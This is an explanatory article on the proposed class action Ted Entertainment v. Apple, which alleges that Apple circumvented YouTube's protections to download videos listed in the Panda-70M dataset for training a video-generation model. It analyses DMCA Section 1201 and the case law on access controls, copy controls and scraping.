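# Apple's argument that the YouTube videos in an AI training lawsuit were public

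## The dispute and the law it turns on

*Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* is a proposed class action in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. Three owners of YouTube channels filed it on April 3, 2026: Ted Entertainment, the company behind h3h3Productions; Matt Fisher, who runs MrShortGame Golf; and Golfholics. Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Apple got past YouTube's technical protections to download millions of videos, which it used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generates video from text. The complaint alleges that this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that, among other things, bans getting past certain digital locks on copyrighted works. On July 1, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that anyone can watch the videos on YouTube, so no lock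 of the relevant kind protects them. The creators amended their complaint, and Apple again asked the court to dismiss it. MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on October 9 that the suit could proceed. YouTube is not a party. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* notes that the same channels filed equivalent suits against Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Snap.

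### The stage the case has reached

A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case early because the complaint, even if every fact in it is true, states no valid legal claim. The judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Complaint* (2026) says that the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations and reads them in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs. The court can dismiss the case if the legal theory is invalid or if the alleged facts do not support a valid one. Plaintiffs cannot avoid dismissal just by reciting the words of a statute, because courts disregard bare legal conclusions. In Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the creators describe their burden as modest. They must plausibly allege that a technical measure controls access to their works and that Apple circumvented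 it to reach them.

Apple had to argue from the creators' version of events, so its brief neither admits nor disproves that the company downloaded anything. Its lawyers used the word "allegedly" repeatedly for that reason. They argued that the conduct described in the complaint would not break this particular law even if it happened. Some press coverage treated the allegations as fact. The summary line of an article by Chawake (2026), *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, refers to "the videos it used for AI training", and HotHardware ran the headline *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case*. Judge Seeborg's October ruling let the suit go forward but did not find that Apple took the videos.

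The suit is so far only a proposed class action. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result generally binds the whole group. A judge must first certify the class, which requires finding, among other things, that its members share common questions and that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of theirs. A ruling on a motion to dismiss does not certify a class. The creators want to represent US creators and rights-holders whose YouTube videos Apple "accessed at the file level" through circumvention. HotHardware reported that the court had not certified a class when Apple filed its first motion in July.

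### What Section 1201 bans

Copyright gives an owner exclusive rights over acts such as copying a work, distributing it or performing it in public, but not over reading or watching it. A person who breaks into a locked room to read a manuscript may commit a crime, but does not infringe the copyright. Before 1998, breaking a digital lock to read or watch a work was not infringement either, although computer-crime and telecommunications laws covered some cases. In the 1990s the United States ratified two international treaties that required it to protect copyright owners' technical measures against circumvention. Congress responded with the DMCA, which added Section 1201 to the Copyright Act and made circumvention a legal wrong separate from infringement.

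The central ban is in Section 1201(a)(1)(A), which the U.S. Copyright Office publishes in *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. Both sides in the Apple case rely heavily on two definitions of those terms in the same subsection.

The first definition, in Section 1201(a)(3)(B), covers the phrase "effectively controls access". A measure meets it if gaining access to the work requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority. A password is information, and running a decryption routine is a process. The measure must impose this requirement "in the ordinary course of its operation". Marybeth Peters, who headed the Copyright Office when Congress was considering the DMCA, testified that this phrase excludes technologies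 that control access only incidentally, or only when someone uses them in an unusual way.

Even a weak lock can satisfy the word "effectively." Apple's own brief cites *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, a 2000 decision on DVD encryption in which the court looked at how the technology functions, not how often it succeeds. Otherwise the ban would protect only locks that nobody had broken, and it would have little effect.

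Section 1201 does not define "access", and much of the dispute is about what the word means. In Apple's view, a person who can stream a video already has access to the work, so the steps YouTube takes to keep the underlying file out of reach do not control access to anything new. In the creators' view, each route to the work counts separately, and permission to stream is not permission to fetch the file. YouTube's steps then look much more like access controls.

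The other definition, in Section 1201(a)(3)(A), covers circumvention. It lists two examples, descrambling a scrambled work and decrypting an encrypted one, followed by a catch-all for any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure. The catch-all is broad, especially the word "avoid," and the parties disagree about how far the two examples narrow it.

In every case, the person must act without the copyright owner's authority. The creator of the video is the copyright owner, but YouTube operates the protections, so the creators allege that anyone who uploads a video authorizes and instructs YouTube to protect it.

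### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 covers trafficking in circumvention tools as well as acts of circumvention. Section 1201(a)(2) bans a person from making, importing, offering or providing a tool for circumventing an access control if circumvention is its main purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the person markets it for circumvention.

Section 1201(b) contains nearly the same trafficking ban for copy controls, which Apple's briefs call "use controls." A copy control lets people see a work but limits what they can do with it. In the statute's words, it "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of one of the copyright owner's rights. A 2017 Copyright Office report gives the example of software that stops a reader from copying an e-book after downloading it. A password required to open the e-book would be an access control.

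What Section 1201(b) lacks is any ban on the act of defeating the measure. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), describes the resulting pattern in the same way as Apple does:

| Type of measure | Does the statute ban the act of getting past it? | Does it ban trafficking in tools for getting past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes: Section 1201(a)(1)(A) | Yes: Section 1201(a)(2) |
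| Copy control | No | Yes: Section 1201(b)(1) |

Apple cites the Copyright Office's first summary of the DMCA, from December 1998, for the view that Congress deliberately did not ban the act of defeating a copy control, to keep a balance between authors and the public. According to the summary, copying a work can be lawful in some circumstances, so a person who defeats a copy control may be doing nothing wrong. Where the copying is unlawful, the owner can already sue for infringement.

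The whole case depends on this omission. If YouTube's measures are only copy controls, Section 1201(a) does not apply to them. Section 1201(b) does, but it bans only trafficking in tools, and the creators do not accuse Apple of that. Apple could then have circumvented all of YouTube's measures millions of times without violating either provision. It might still have infringed copyrights or breached YouTube's terms of service, but the creators brought neither claim, so their suit would fail.

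A single measure can control both access and copying, for example by encrypting a film and also preventing a person who has lawfully unlocked it from making copies. Apple accepts that such measures exist but denies that YouTube's are among them. The creators therefore need to show only that YouTube's protections control access, whether or not they also restrict copying.

### Why the creators did not sue for infringement

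The creators pleaded a single cause of action, under Section 1201(a)(1)(A). They did not bring a copyright infringement claim, although they accuse Apple of "massive and ongoing infringement". Downloading a video makes a copy of it, and unauthorized copying is the usual basis for an infringement claim.

The complaint gives registration as one reason for suing over the circumvention of access controls rather than infringement. Copyright arises as soon as someone records a work, so an unregistered video is still a protected work under Section 1201. But Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act generally requires the owner of a US work to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs state that most YouTube videos are not registered and that a circumvention claim does not require registration.

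Registering now would only partly solve the problem, because Section 412 generally rules out statutory damages (amounts set by law that don't require proof of actual loss) for infringement that began before registration. An infringement class action would shrink to the minority of YouTube creators who had registered their videos, whereas the DMCA has its own remedies, including statutory damages, for people injured by a violation of Section 1201.

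Fair use was probably a consideration too, judging by the structure of the suit, because an infringement claim would have let Apple raise a defense whose application to AI training US courts had not settled by late 2026. Fair use permits some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. The Rio Times, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), reported that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling did not settle how fair use applies to generative AI. Apple's lead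 lawyer, Dale Cendali, also represents Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, in the ROSS case, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim*.

### Whether fair use can answer the claim

Lawyers and courts disagree about whether a defendant can raise fair use against a Section 1201(a) claim. Under Section 1201(c)(1), the statute's one sentence on the subject, nothing in the section affects "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". On the narrower reading, this preserves fair use as a defense to infringement, where it already applied, but gives no defense to a person who breaks an access control. The Second Circuit read it roughly this way in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), holding that the DMCA "does not concern itself with the use" of works once circumvention has occurred. Opponents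 of this reading argue that a ban on accessing a work at all can eliminate fair use in practice, and that this is hard to reconcile with a clause meant to leave fair use untouched.

Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs argue that Congress protected lawful uses through exemptions to the ban on circumvention, rather than through a general fair use defense. Some exemptions are in the statute itself, such as those for certain library uses, encryption research and security testing. Others come from a rulemaking every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress exempts users of particular classes of works if the ban is hindering their lawful uses. The plaintiffs add that no exemption covers the mass downloading of YouTube videos for commercial use, and that Apple has never sought one. The structure of the statute gives their argument some support, because many of the people who apply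 for exemptions would not need them if fair use were a general defense to circumvention.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a circumvention claim requires a link between the circumvention and an act of infringement. Some require one, as the Federal Circuit did in a 2004 case about garage-door openers. Where a court requires that link, fair use can matter indirectly, because a fair use is not an infringement. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, rejected the requirement in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a more recent decision in which a New York court declined to choose between the two positions because it found a sufficient link to infringement.

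Under *MDY*, the creators do not need to connect Apple's alleged circumvention to any infringement. In the same opinion, the Ninth Circuit left open whether fair use might be a defense to a Section 1201 claim. Apple did not raise that defense in its July motion. Instead, it cited *MDY*'s separation of circumvention from infringement as grounds for striking the creators' requests for infringement-related relief.

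## From link datasets to the complaint of April 2026

The complaint's main evidence that Apple downloaded the videos is a research paper in which Apple employees named a dataset called Panda-70M among their sources of training data. Panda-70M lists clips of YouTube videos but doesn't contain the videos. The creators suing Apple therefore infer that it fetched them from YouTube, and that it could not have fetched so many without getting past YouTube's protections. The complaint contains no server log, email or witness showing that Apple downloaded a video.

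### How a list of links becomes training data

A model that generates video from text learns from short video clips, each paired with a sentence describing it. Good descriptions are scarce. Subtitles record what people say, which is often not what the camera shows, and paying people to describe millions of videos would cost too much. Researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and at two universities built the Panda-70M dataset to fill this gap, using software to write the descriptions.

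*Panda-70M* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started with 3.8 million long videos from HD-VILA-100M, an older public dataset. Software cut each video wherever the scene changed abruptly, then rejoined neighboring pieces whose images were nearly alike, so that the clips would be coherent without being too short. This produced 70.8 million clips averaging 8.5 seconds.

To caption the clips, the team considered 31 models and kept eight that had done well in a user study. Each proposed a caption for every clip, using some combination of the images, title, description and subtitles. Human annotators chose the best caption for 100,000 clips. The team trained a ninth model on those choices and used it to pick captions for the whole dataset. The researchers wanted several models because no single one captioned more than 31 percent of a sample of videos well, but at least one model did for 84.7 percent.

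The 70 million clips in Panda-70M come from far fewer videos. By Snap's figures, each source video yielded about 19 clips, which together run for a little over two and a half minutes. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs put the number of source videos at 3,098,462, about 18 percent below Snap's figure, and do not explain where their count comes from. Panda-70M draws on HD-VILA-100M, which dates from 2022, so it cannot include videos uploaded after that earlier dataset's release. Most of the source videos contain a lot of speech, such as news, television shows and instructional videos, which may be why a podcast channel and two golf channels appear in Panda-70M.

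Snap distributes very little of this material itself. The dataset's project page, *Panda-70M* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2024), provides the full training list as a 2.73-gigabyte file, while the clips would fill about 36 terabytes. According to the complaint, the list identifies each clip by the address of its source video and a timestamp. The page also provides code for downloading. The user's software fetches the listed videos from YouTube, cuts out the clips and pairs each one with its caption.

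Compilers who publish only a list of links avoid the expense of hosting the videos and the legal risk of distributing copies, both of which fall to the user instead. Snap permits only non-commercial research use of its list and code. The creators object that Snap never had any rights in the videos to license. In January 2026, they sued Snap over its own alleged scraping (Ted Entertainment, *Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

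The creators also allege that a user has to return to YouTube for every clip, so each clip involves a separate act of circumvention. It is doubtful that the user has to return, because someone who has downloaded a source video can cut all of its clips from that one copy. The number of downloads matters because the creators are asking for damages per violation. If Apple fetched everything on the list, the number could be closer to three million than to seventy million.

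### What Apple's researchers published

The paper that the creators cite is *STIV* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, December 2024), by researchers at Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles. It presents a method for generating video from a text prompt, with or without a starting image. The largest model has 8.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers name Panda-70M and an in-house collection of 42 million videos as their data sources, from which they assembled more than 90 million pairs of videos and captions.

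The creators quote the paper's sentence about its sources only up to "Panda-70M", leaving out the in-house collection. The paper does not explain where the 42 million internal videos came from or how many of the 90 million pairs came from each source.

Lin and colleagues describe their use of Panda-70M in more detail. They ran software over the video frames to remove abrupt transitions and scored the clips for qualities such as motion and visual appeal, which gave them a smaller set they called Panda-30M. They filtered it again to make Panda-10M, a smaller set of higher-quality clips, and found that a model trained on it did slightly better on most measures. They also tried new ways of captioning the clips. For the final tuning of their best models, they used 20,000 videos filtered from Panda-70M.

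These details are stronger evidence for the creators than the sentence the creators quote. Nobody can measure the motion in a clip from a link and a caption, so the researchers must have had the video for tens of millions of Panda-70M clips. Since Snap does not distribute the videos, somebody presumably fetched them from YouTube. The paper does not state who did so or how. It could have been Apple's staff, a contractor, or another group that passed on a copy.

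Lin and colleagues present their work as an open recipe for other researchers to build on, and their paper does not describe a commercial product. The creators allege that Apple plans to commercialize the model and that it is "not a research tool". Their complaint calls it "Apple AI Video", the creators' own label, which AppleInsider's *Apple may have scraped YouTube videos without permission for AI training* repeated in quotation marks. Whether the model is commercial may matter less than either side's wording implies, because Section 1201(a)(1)(A) does not require a commercial purpose.

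Apple researchers used the dataset again after STIV. *STARFlow-V* (2025) reports training a video model on "the high-quality subset of Panda" and an in-house collection of stock video, about 70 million text-video pairs in all. The complaint does not cite this paper, but it alleges that Apple built further datasets of its own by scraping YouTube. The mention of stock video is slight evidence against that allegation, since companies normally license stock footage, but the two papers do not establish that the stock collection and the 42 million internal videos are the same.

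### The 2024 subtitles dataset

Some press coverage has linked the suit to 173,536 videos from 48,000 channels. Those numbers come from an investigation that Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, published with *Wired* in July 2024, and neither appears in the complaint. The investigation reported that Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies had trained AI models on a dataset called YouTube Subtitles, which contains the videos' subtitles but no images. YouTube Subtitles is part of the Pile, a large collection of text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020.

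Apple had used the Pile to train OpenELM, a small language model that it released openly in April 2024. After the investigation appeared, Apple told the news site 9to5Mac that OpenELM did not power any of its AI or machine learning features, including Apple Intelligence. Apple described OpenELM as a contribution to research and said it had no plans for new versions.

The data also reached Apple in a different way. The Pile includes the subtitle text itself, so a company could train on it without requesting anything from YouTube. Training on Panda-70M requires the videos, and the creators' claim concerns how Apple got them. Apple's 2024 statement was about OpenELM, not its video models.

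### How YouTube delivers a video

According to the complaint, every YouTube video has two addresses. The page URL leads to the page where people watch the video, and it is the address they share. The file URL, which viewers do not see, is the address the video data come from.

When someone opens the page, YouTube sends the browser a player and playback data, including a scrambled value. The player unscrambles the value, uses it to form a working file URL and requests the video in short segments. YouTube's servers check the requests and send the segments, and the player assembles them into a continuous video. The viewer's device therefore receives the video, but YouTube does not provide a complete file to keep.

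YouTube Premium subscribers can download videos, but only within YouTube's app and for a limited time. The creators call this offline streaming because subscribers cannot move the file to another device or open it in other software.

All of this is the creators' description, not YouTube's.

### The five measures

The creators list five protections and allege that each one is an access control in its own right.

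The **rolling cipher** scrambles a value needed for the file URL, and YouTube changes the scrambling periodically. The server delivers the video only if the requesting software has unscrambled that value correctly. The cipher checks whether the software did the right computation, not who the viewer is or whether they have paid. The creators describe it first as the scrambling of one value and then as encryption of the whole file URL, but either way it protects the address. They do not allege that YouTube encrypts the video itself, the way film studios encrypt films on DVDs.

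YouTube sets **limits by IP address**, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. It monitors how many requests come from each address and how often. If an address exceeds its thresholds, YouTube can slow down or refuse further requests, or block the address. These limits are meant to stop bulk collection even by software that can produce valid file URLs.

**Short-lived session URLs** are file URLs that contain an expiry time and information tying them to a particular viewing session and player. The server checks these details and rejects the request if the time has run out or the session has ended. A saved link soon stops working, so software that collects videos in bulk has to keep obtaining new ones.

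**CAPTCHA challenges** are tests designed to be easy for people and hard for software. YouTube may present one if traffic from a source looks automated, and it then sends no more video data until someone completes the test.

Proof-of-origin tokens are cryptographic data sent with requests for video segments. YouTube's servers check them to confirm that each request comes from approved software during actual playback. If a token is missing, forged or reused, YouTube refuses the request or degrades the delivery.

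The five measures differ in how often they operate:

| Measure | When it applies, according to the creators | What an ordinary viewer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | At every playback | Nothing, because the player unscrambles the value |
| Limits by IP address | YouTube counts requests all the time, but acts only above a threshold | Normally nothing |
| Session URLs | At every playback | Nothing, because the player obtains new links |
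| CAPTCHA challenges | Only when traffic looks automated or suspicious | Normally nothing, and occasionally a test |
| Proof-of-origin tokens | At every request for a segment | Nothing, because the player supplies the token |

The middle column matters because an access control must work "in the ordinary course of its operation". The rolling cipher, session URLs and tokens fit this description fairly well, since every playback depends on them, even if the viewer is unaware of it. IP limits and CAPTCHAs are harder for the creators to rely on, because they don't affect most viewers.

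Apple groups the measures differently in its July motion, *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026). It calls the IP limits, session URLs and CAPTCHAs "Automation Detectors", and the rolling cipher and tokens "File Location Maps", which it says only conceal where a file is. Apple argues that YouTube users "may never encounter the measures" when they watch the creators' videos. That argument works for IP limits and CAPTCHAs, but it is hard to reconcile with the creators' account that the player needs a session URL each time.

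Apple's lawyers also describe the file URL as a permanent address that anyone who knows it can use. They compare YouTube's protections to a treasure map, with the file lying in the open. The complaint gives this argument some support, because it refers to YouTube issuing temporary URLs "after a valid media URL is generated", which could mean that there is a permanent address behind the temporary one. But the creators also allege that automated software "cannot rely on a static link" and that the server will not deliver the file until the software has unscrambled the value. Apple's reading seems strained, particularly at a stage when the court has to read the complaint in the creators' favor.

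The creators weaken their own complaint in places by describing the measures as ways to stop copying, which makes them sound more like copy controls than access controls. They write, for instance, that the rolling cipher "impedes an ordinary user from creating a permanent, unrestricted download".

### YouTube's Terms of Service

The creators rely on YouTube's Terms of Service as well as its technology. The terms, as the creators quote them, forbid people to access, reproduce, download or otherwise use any content unless the service expressly authorizes it or they have written permission from YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders. People who upload videos grant a license to YouTube and its other users, but it gives those users no right to use the content "independent of the Service". The creators take this to mean that the public has permission to stream their videos on YouTube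 but not to obtain the files.

They also quote Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, who spoke to Bloomberg in April 2024 about reports that OpenAI had trained its video model on YouTube videos. Mohan said that downloading transcripts or "video bits" would be a clear violation of the terms.

Terms of service are a contract and do not physically block access, so they cannot be an access control. They are relevant to the other part of the creators' case, that Apple acted without the copyright owner's authority, but they help both sides there. The creators acknowledge in the complaint that uploaders license other users "to access content through YouTube's services", and Apple quotes this passage as an admission that the public already has access.

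### What the creators allege that Apple did

Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs allege that Apple circumvented all five measures, and that circumventing any one of them is enough for liability. They plead most of the methods "on information and belief", meaning that they believe these allegations but cannot yet confirm them.

The creators allege that Apple dealt with the rolling cipher by using yt-dlp, an open-source downloading program, or a similar tool that reproduces the player's unscrambling. Apple allegedly avoided the IP limits by using virtual machines (simulated computers that typically run in data centers) and switching to a new IP address when YouTube blocked an old one. The creators also allege that Apple's software automatically renewed expired links, spread requests over many machines to keep CAPTCHAs from interrupting it, and extracted, copied or reused the credentials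 that YouTube expects from an approved player.

The allegation about the rolling cipher is the best supported. If YouTube's server delivers nothing until software has unscrambled the value, whoever downloaded the videos outside YouTube's player must have used something else to unscramble it. Similar reasoning applies to the session URLs and tokens, if YouTube was using them at the time. The complaint does not give dates for the introduction of each measure or for the alleged downloads. Panda-70M came out in February 2024 and the STIV paper that December, so any downloading from the list for STIV probably took place between those dates.

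The creators infer from the number of videos that Apple got around the IP limits and CAPTCHAs. They contend that a single computer with a fixed address would have hit a block almost immediately, and that the volume makes any other explanation "implausible". They do not identify a particular block that Apple evaded or a CAPTCHA that it defeated. Apple may have spread its requests so thinly that it never triggered either measure, and the parties disagree about whether that would count as circumvention.

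It is also uncertain who downloaded the videos. The creators allege that Apple acted "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates", and they expect to learn of any data purchases from third parties during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. If Apple received the videos from someone who had already downloaded them, the creators would have to show that Apple was legally responsible for the circumvention. Courts often allow plaintiffs some leeway over such details when the defendant holds the records, as Apple would here.

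The creators connect their videos to the case through Panda-70M. Ted Entertainment has published more than 5,800 videos on YouTube, and 438 of them are in the dataset, 155 from the h3h3Productions channel and 283 from H3 Podcast Highlights. Golfholics has 62 videos in it, and Matt Fisher has eight. A listing does not prove that Apple trained on a video, because Lin and colleagues kept fewer than half of the clips for Panda-30M. But the claim is about getting past YouTube's protections, not training. Apple's researchers would have needed a copy of a clip to score it, even if they then discarded it.

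### The proposed class and the relief

The creators filed the complaint alongside similar suits against Amazon and OpenAI, and Law360 covered all three in *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*. The proposed class definition in the Apple case does not mention any particular dataset, so the class is not limited to people whose videos are in Panda-70M. The creators estimate that the class has thousands of members and propose to identify them by matching the video addresses in Apple's datasets to YouTube channels. This should be easier than finding the members of many other classes.

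The class definition includes only people whose videos Apple obtained through circumvention, so a court must decide whether Apple circumvented anything before it can tell who belongs to the class. Lawyers call this a fail-safe class, because if the defendant wins, the class has no members and the judgment binds nobody. Courts often object to such definitions, but plaintiffs can usually rewrite them, and the creators reserved the right to do so.

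The creators allege that companies have begun to pay for video to train AI models, and that Apple deprived them of license fees and held back the growth of that market by taking videos without paying. They also say they have lost control over their work and cannot get it back, because a trained model cannot delete what it has absorbed. They warn that people will upload less to YouTube if companies can ignore its protections.

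The plaintiffs ask the court to certify the class and to declare that Apple willfully circumvented YouTube's protections. They want statutory damages up to the legal maximum for each violation, along with attorneys' fees, costs and interest. They also demand a jury trial and request preliminary and permanent injunctions ordering Apple to stop infringing their copyrights, even though the complaint contains no infringement claim.

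## What courts had decided before Apple's motion, 2000 to June 2026

When Apple filed its motion, US courts had been interpreting Section 1201(a) for 26 years, mostly in disputes over DVDs, printers and computer games. The Ninth Circuit's decisions in *MDY v. Blizzard* and *Disney v. VidAngel* carry the most weight because they bind Judge Seeborg. Decisions by other appeals courts and by trial judges, including those in his own district, may persuade him but are not binding.

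### Watching a DVD and decrypting it

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System. Only a player with the right keys could play them, and manufacturers obtained keys by accepting a license that required them to prevent copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew online wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs without a license. Eric Corley posted it on his hacker magazine's website, and eight studios sued him under the ban on trafficking in tools that circumvent access controls.

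The studios won at trial in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), and the Second Circuit upheld the judgment a year later in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It held that the statute excuses people whom the owner has authorized to decrypt a DVD, and that permission to view a film does not include permission to decrypt it. The court thus rejected Corley's argument that anyone who buys a DVD has the studio's authority to watch it and so circumvents nothing by decrypting it. The creators suing Apple make much the same argument as the Second Circuit, that permission to stream a video does not include permission to fetch its file.

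DVD encryption covers the film itself, so a person who has the disc but no licensed player can't watch it. YouTube, by contrast, sends its player to everyone who opens the page. The DVD cases help the creators more if a judge sees that player as the equivalent of a licensed DVD player than if the judge sees it as proof that YouTube withholds nothing from the public.

### Lexmark's printers

The best precedent for Apple's side comes from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empty ones. To stop other firms from refilling them, it put a chip in each cartridge. The chip and the printer exchanged calculated values, and the printer would not run unless they matched. Static Control Components sold refillers a chip that imitated Lexmark's. Lexmark sued, claiming among other things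 that the exchange controlled access to the copyrighted program that ran the printer.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit threw out Lexmark's preliminary injunction. Anyone who bought a printer could read the whole program directly from its memory, because Lexmark had not encrypted it. The exchange between the chips stopped people from running the program but not from obtaining it. The court compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house, which does not control access to the house if the front door has no lock.

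YouTube is roughly the reverse. Anyone can watch a video, but the creators say the file is behind a barrier. If one open route to a work is enough to defeat the claim, as in *Lexmark*, Apple should win. The creators can answer that the open route in *Lexmark* led to the complete program, which a person could copy and keep, whereas a stream does not give the viewer a file. The Sixth Circuit also distinguished the DVD cases because DVD encryption blocked both the data on the disc and the film that the viewer would see.

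### World of Warcraft and the link to infringement

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is harder to assign to either side. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the early levels of World of Warcraft while its owner was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, responded with a program called Warden. One part of Warden scanned a player's computer for forbidden software before the game could connect to Blizzard's servers, and another checked its memory periodically during play. If Warden found a bot, Blizzard could refuse the connection or cut it off. Blizzard argued that MDY was trafficking in a tool for circumventing an access control.

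The Ninth Circuit considered three parts of the game separately. The first two, the program's code and its individual images and sounds, such as a monster's roar, were on the player's hard drive. Players could get at both without connecting to a server, so Warden did not control access to them, and the court noted that *Lexmark* supported that conclusion. The third part was the live experience of moving through the game's world and meeting other players, which existed only while a player was connected. Warden did control access to that, and MDY was liable for helping people get around Warden.

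The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the game's images and sounds helps Apple, because the court held that a measure does not control access to material that people can reach without passing through it. Its ruling on the live game helps the creators. Warden ran in the background to detect automated software, and the court held that it was an access control even though honest players never noticed it. YouTube's measures also run unseen, and several of them target bots. Warden is more comparable to the rolling cipher than to CAPTCHAs, because it scanned everyone who connected.

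In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit also refused to require a link between circumvention and infringement. The Federal Circuit had required one in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage-door openers that ran a small copyrighted program and required a different signal after each use. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. The Federal Circuit reasoned that homeowners were entitled to use the program in an opener they had bought, so the remote did not help anyone infringe. It held that Section 1201(a) covers only access reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Otherwise, a manufacturer could add a few lines of code to any product and use the DMCA to exclude competitors. In *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware* (2005), the same court applied this reasoning to a repair firm that had got past a password system to read a machine's error messages.

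The Ninth Circuit acknowledged those worries but concluded that the statute's text ruled out the requirement. Section 1201(b) refers to the rights of a copyright owner, while Section 1201(a) refers only to a protected work. Descrambling and decrypting, which the statute gives as examples of circumvention, do not necessarily infringe copyright. The court therefore held that Section 1201(a) gives owners a separate right against circumvention.

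The appeals courts still disagreed on this in June 2026. The creators might have satisfied the Federal Circuit's test too, since they accuse Apple of copying their videos without permission.

### VidAngel's filtered films

VidAngel streamed films to customers with the sex, violence or swearing removed. It bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs, decrypted them with widely available software and stored the films on its servers. Disney and other studios sued for infringement and circumvention, and in *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017) the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the service.

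VidAngel argued that it had bought the discs lawfully and that their encryption restricted how buyers used the films, not whether they could see them. The Ninth Circuit held that one measure can control both access and use, and that VidAngel had not escaped liability "simply because there are authorized ways to access the Studios' works". Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs quote that passage against Apple. They read the decision to mean that a YouTube viewer is in the same position as a DVD buyer who can already watch the film, and that having one permitted way to watch does not excuse bypassing protections to gain access another way.

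This decision is the creators' best binding precedent, but it does not settle their case. The discs were encrypted, so nobody could watch the film without a licensed player or a decryption tool. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider a work that its owner lets anyone with a browser watch for free. The court also ruled only on whether the studios were likely to win and did not give a final judgment.

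### Scraping public LinkedIn pages

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) involved conduct much closer to Apple's alleged scraping but concerned a different law. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and used technical measures to block its software. hiQ then asked a court to stop LinkedIn from blocking it.

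LinkedIn relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which bans accessing a computer "without authorization". The Ninth Circuit thought the ban probably did not cover pages open to everyone. It applied an analogy the Supreme Court had used a year earlier in *Van Buren v. United States*, which compared limits on access to gates that are either up or down. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a public website, unlike one that requires a password, has no gate, so a visitor needs no authorization.

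Anyone can open a YouTube page without a password, so the reasoning helps Apple, but only by analogy. The hacking law concerns permission to enter a computer, and the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "authorization". Section 1201(a) concerns access to a copyrighted work, and its definition of an effective control does not mention passwords or whether a page is public. LinkedIn had also cited the DMCA in its original letter to hiQ, but the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that. The court's decision was preliminary, and it left website owners free to pursue scrapers under other laws, including copyright and contract.

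### Yout and the rolling cipher

Yout runs a website where users can paste the address of a YouTube video and receive an audio or video file. In 2019 and 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, sent Google notices stating that Yout circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher. Google removed Yout from its search results, some customers canceled their subscriptions, and Yout lost its PayPal account. Yout sued the RIAA in Connecticut, asking for a declaration that its service was legal.

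This reversed the usual roles, so Yout, as the plaintiff, had to allege facts that plausibly showed it was not violating Section 1201. Judge Stefan Underhill of the US District Court for the District of Connecticut decided that it had not and dismissed the case on September 30, 2022, in his *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

Judge Underhill began with dictionary definitions. To "control" something is to exercise a restraining or directing influence over it, and "access" is the freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something. He concluded that a measure can control access without preventing it. YouTube's page has a play button but no download button, so it directs people to stream. To prove that the files were freely available, Yout's complaint described how anyone could get one by hand by opening the browser's developer tools, finding the address of the video data, changing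 the sequence of numbers after "range=" to start at zero, and saving the result. The judge called this a "side door" and an "extraordinary use" of YouTube that ordinary users would not attempt without instructions from elsewhere.

Like the judge in *Reimerdes*, he gave little weight to how easy the measure was to bypass. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a company that sold DVD-copying software argued that the encryption was ineffective because the keys were widely available online. A California judge replied that a deadbolt is still a lock even if skeleton keys are easy to find. The same reasoning would make it hard for Apple to rely on yt-dlp being free and popular.

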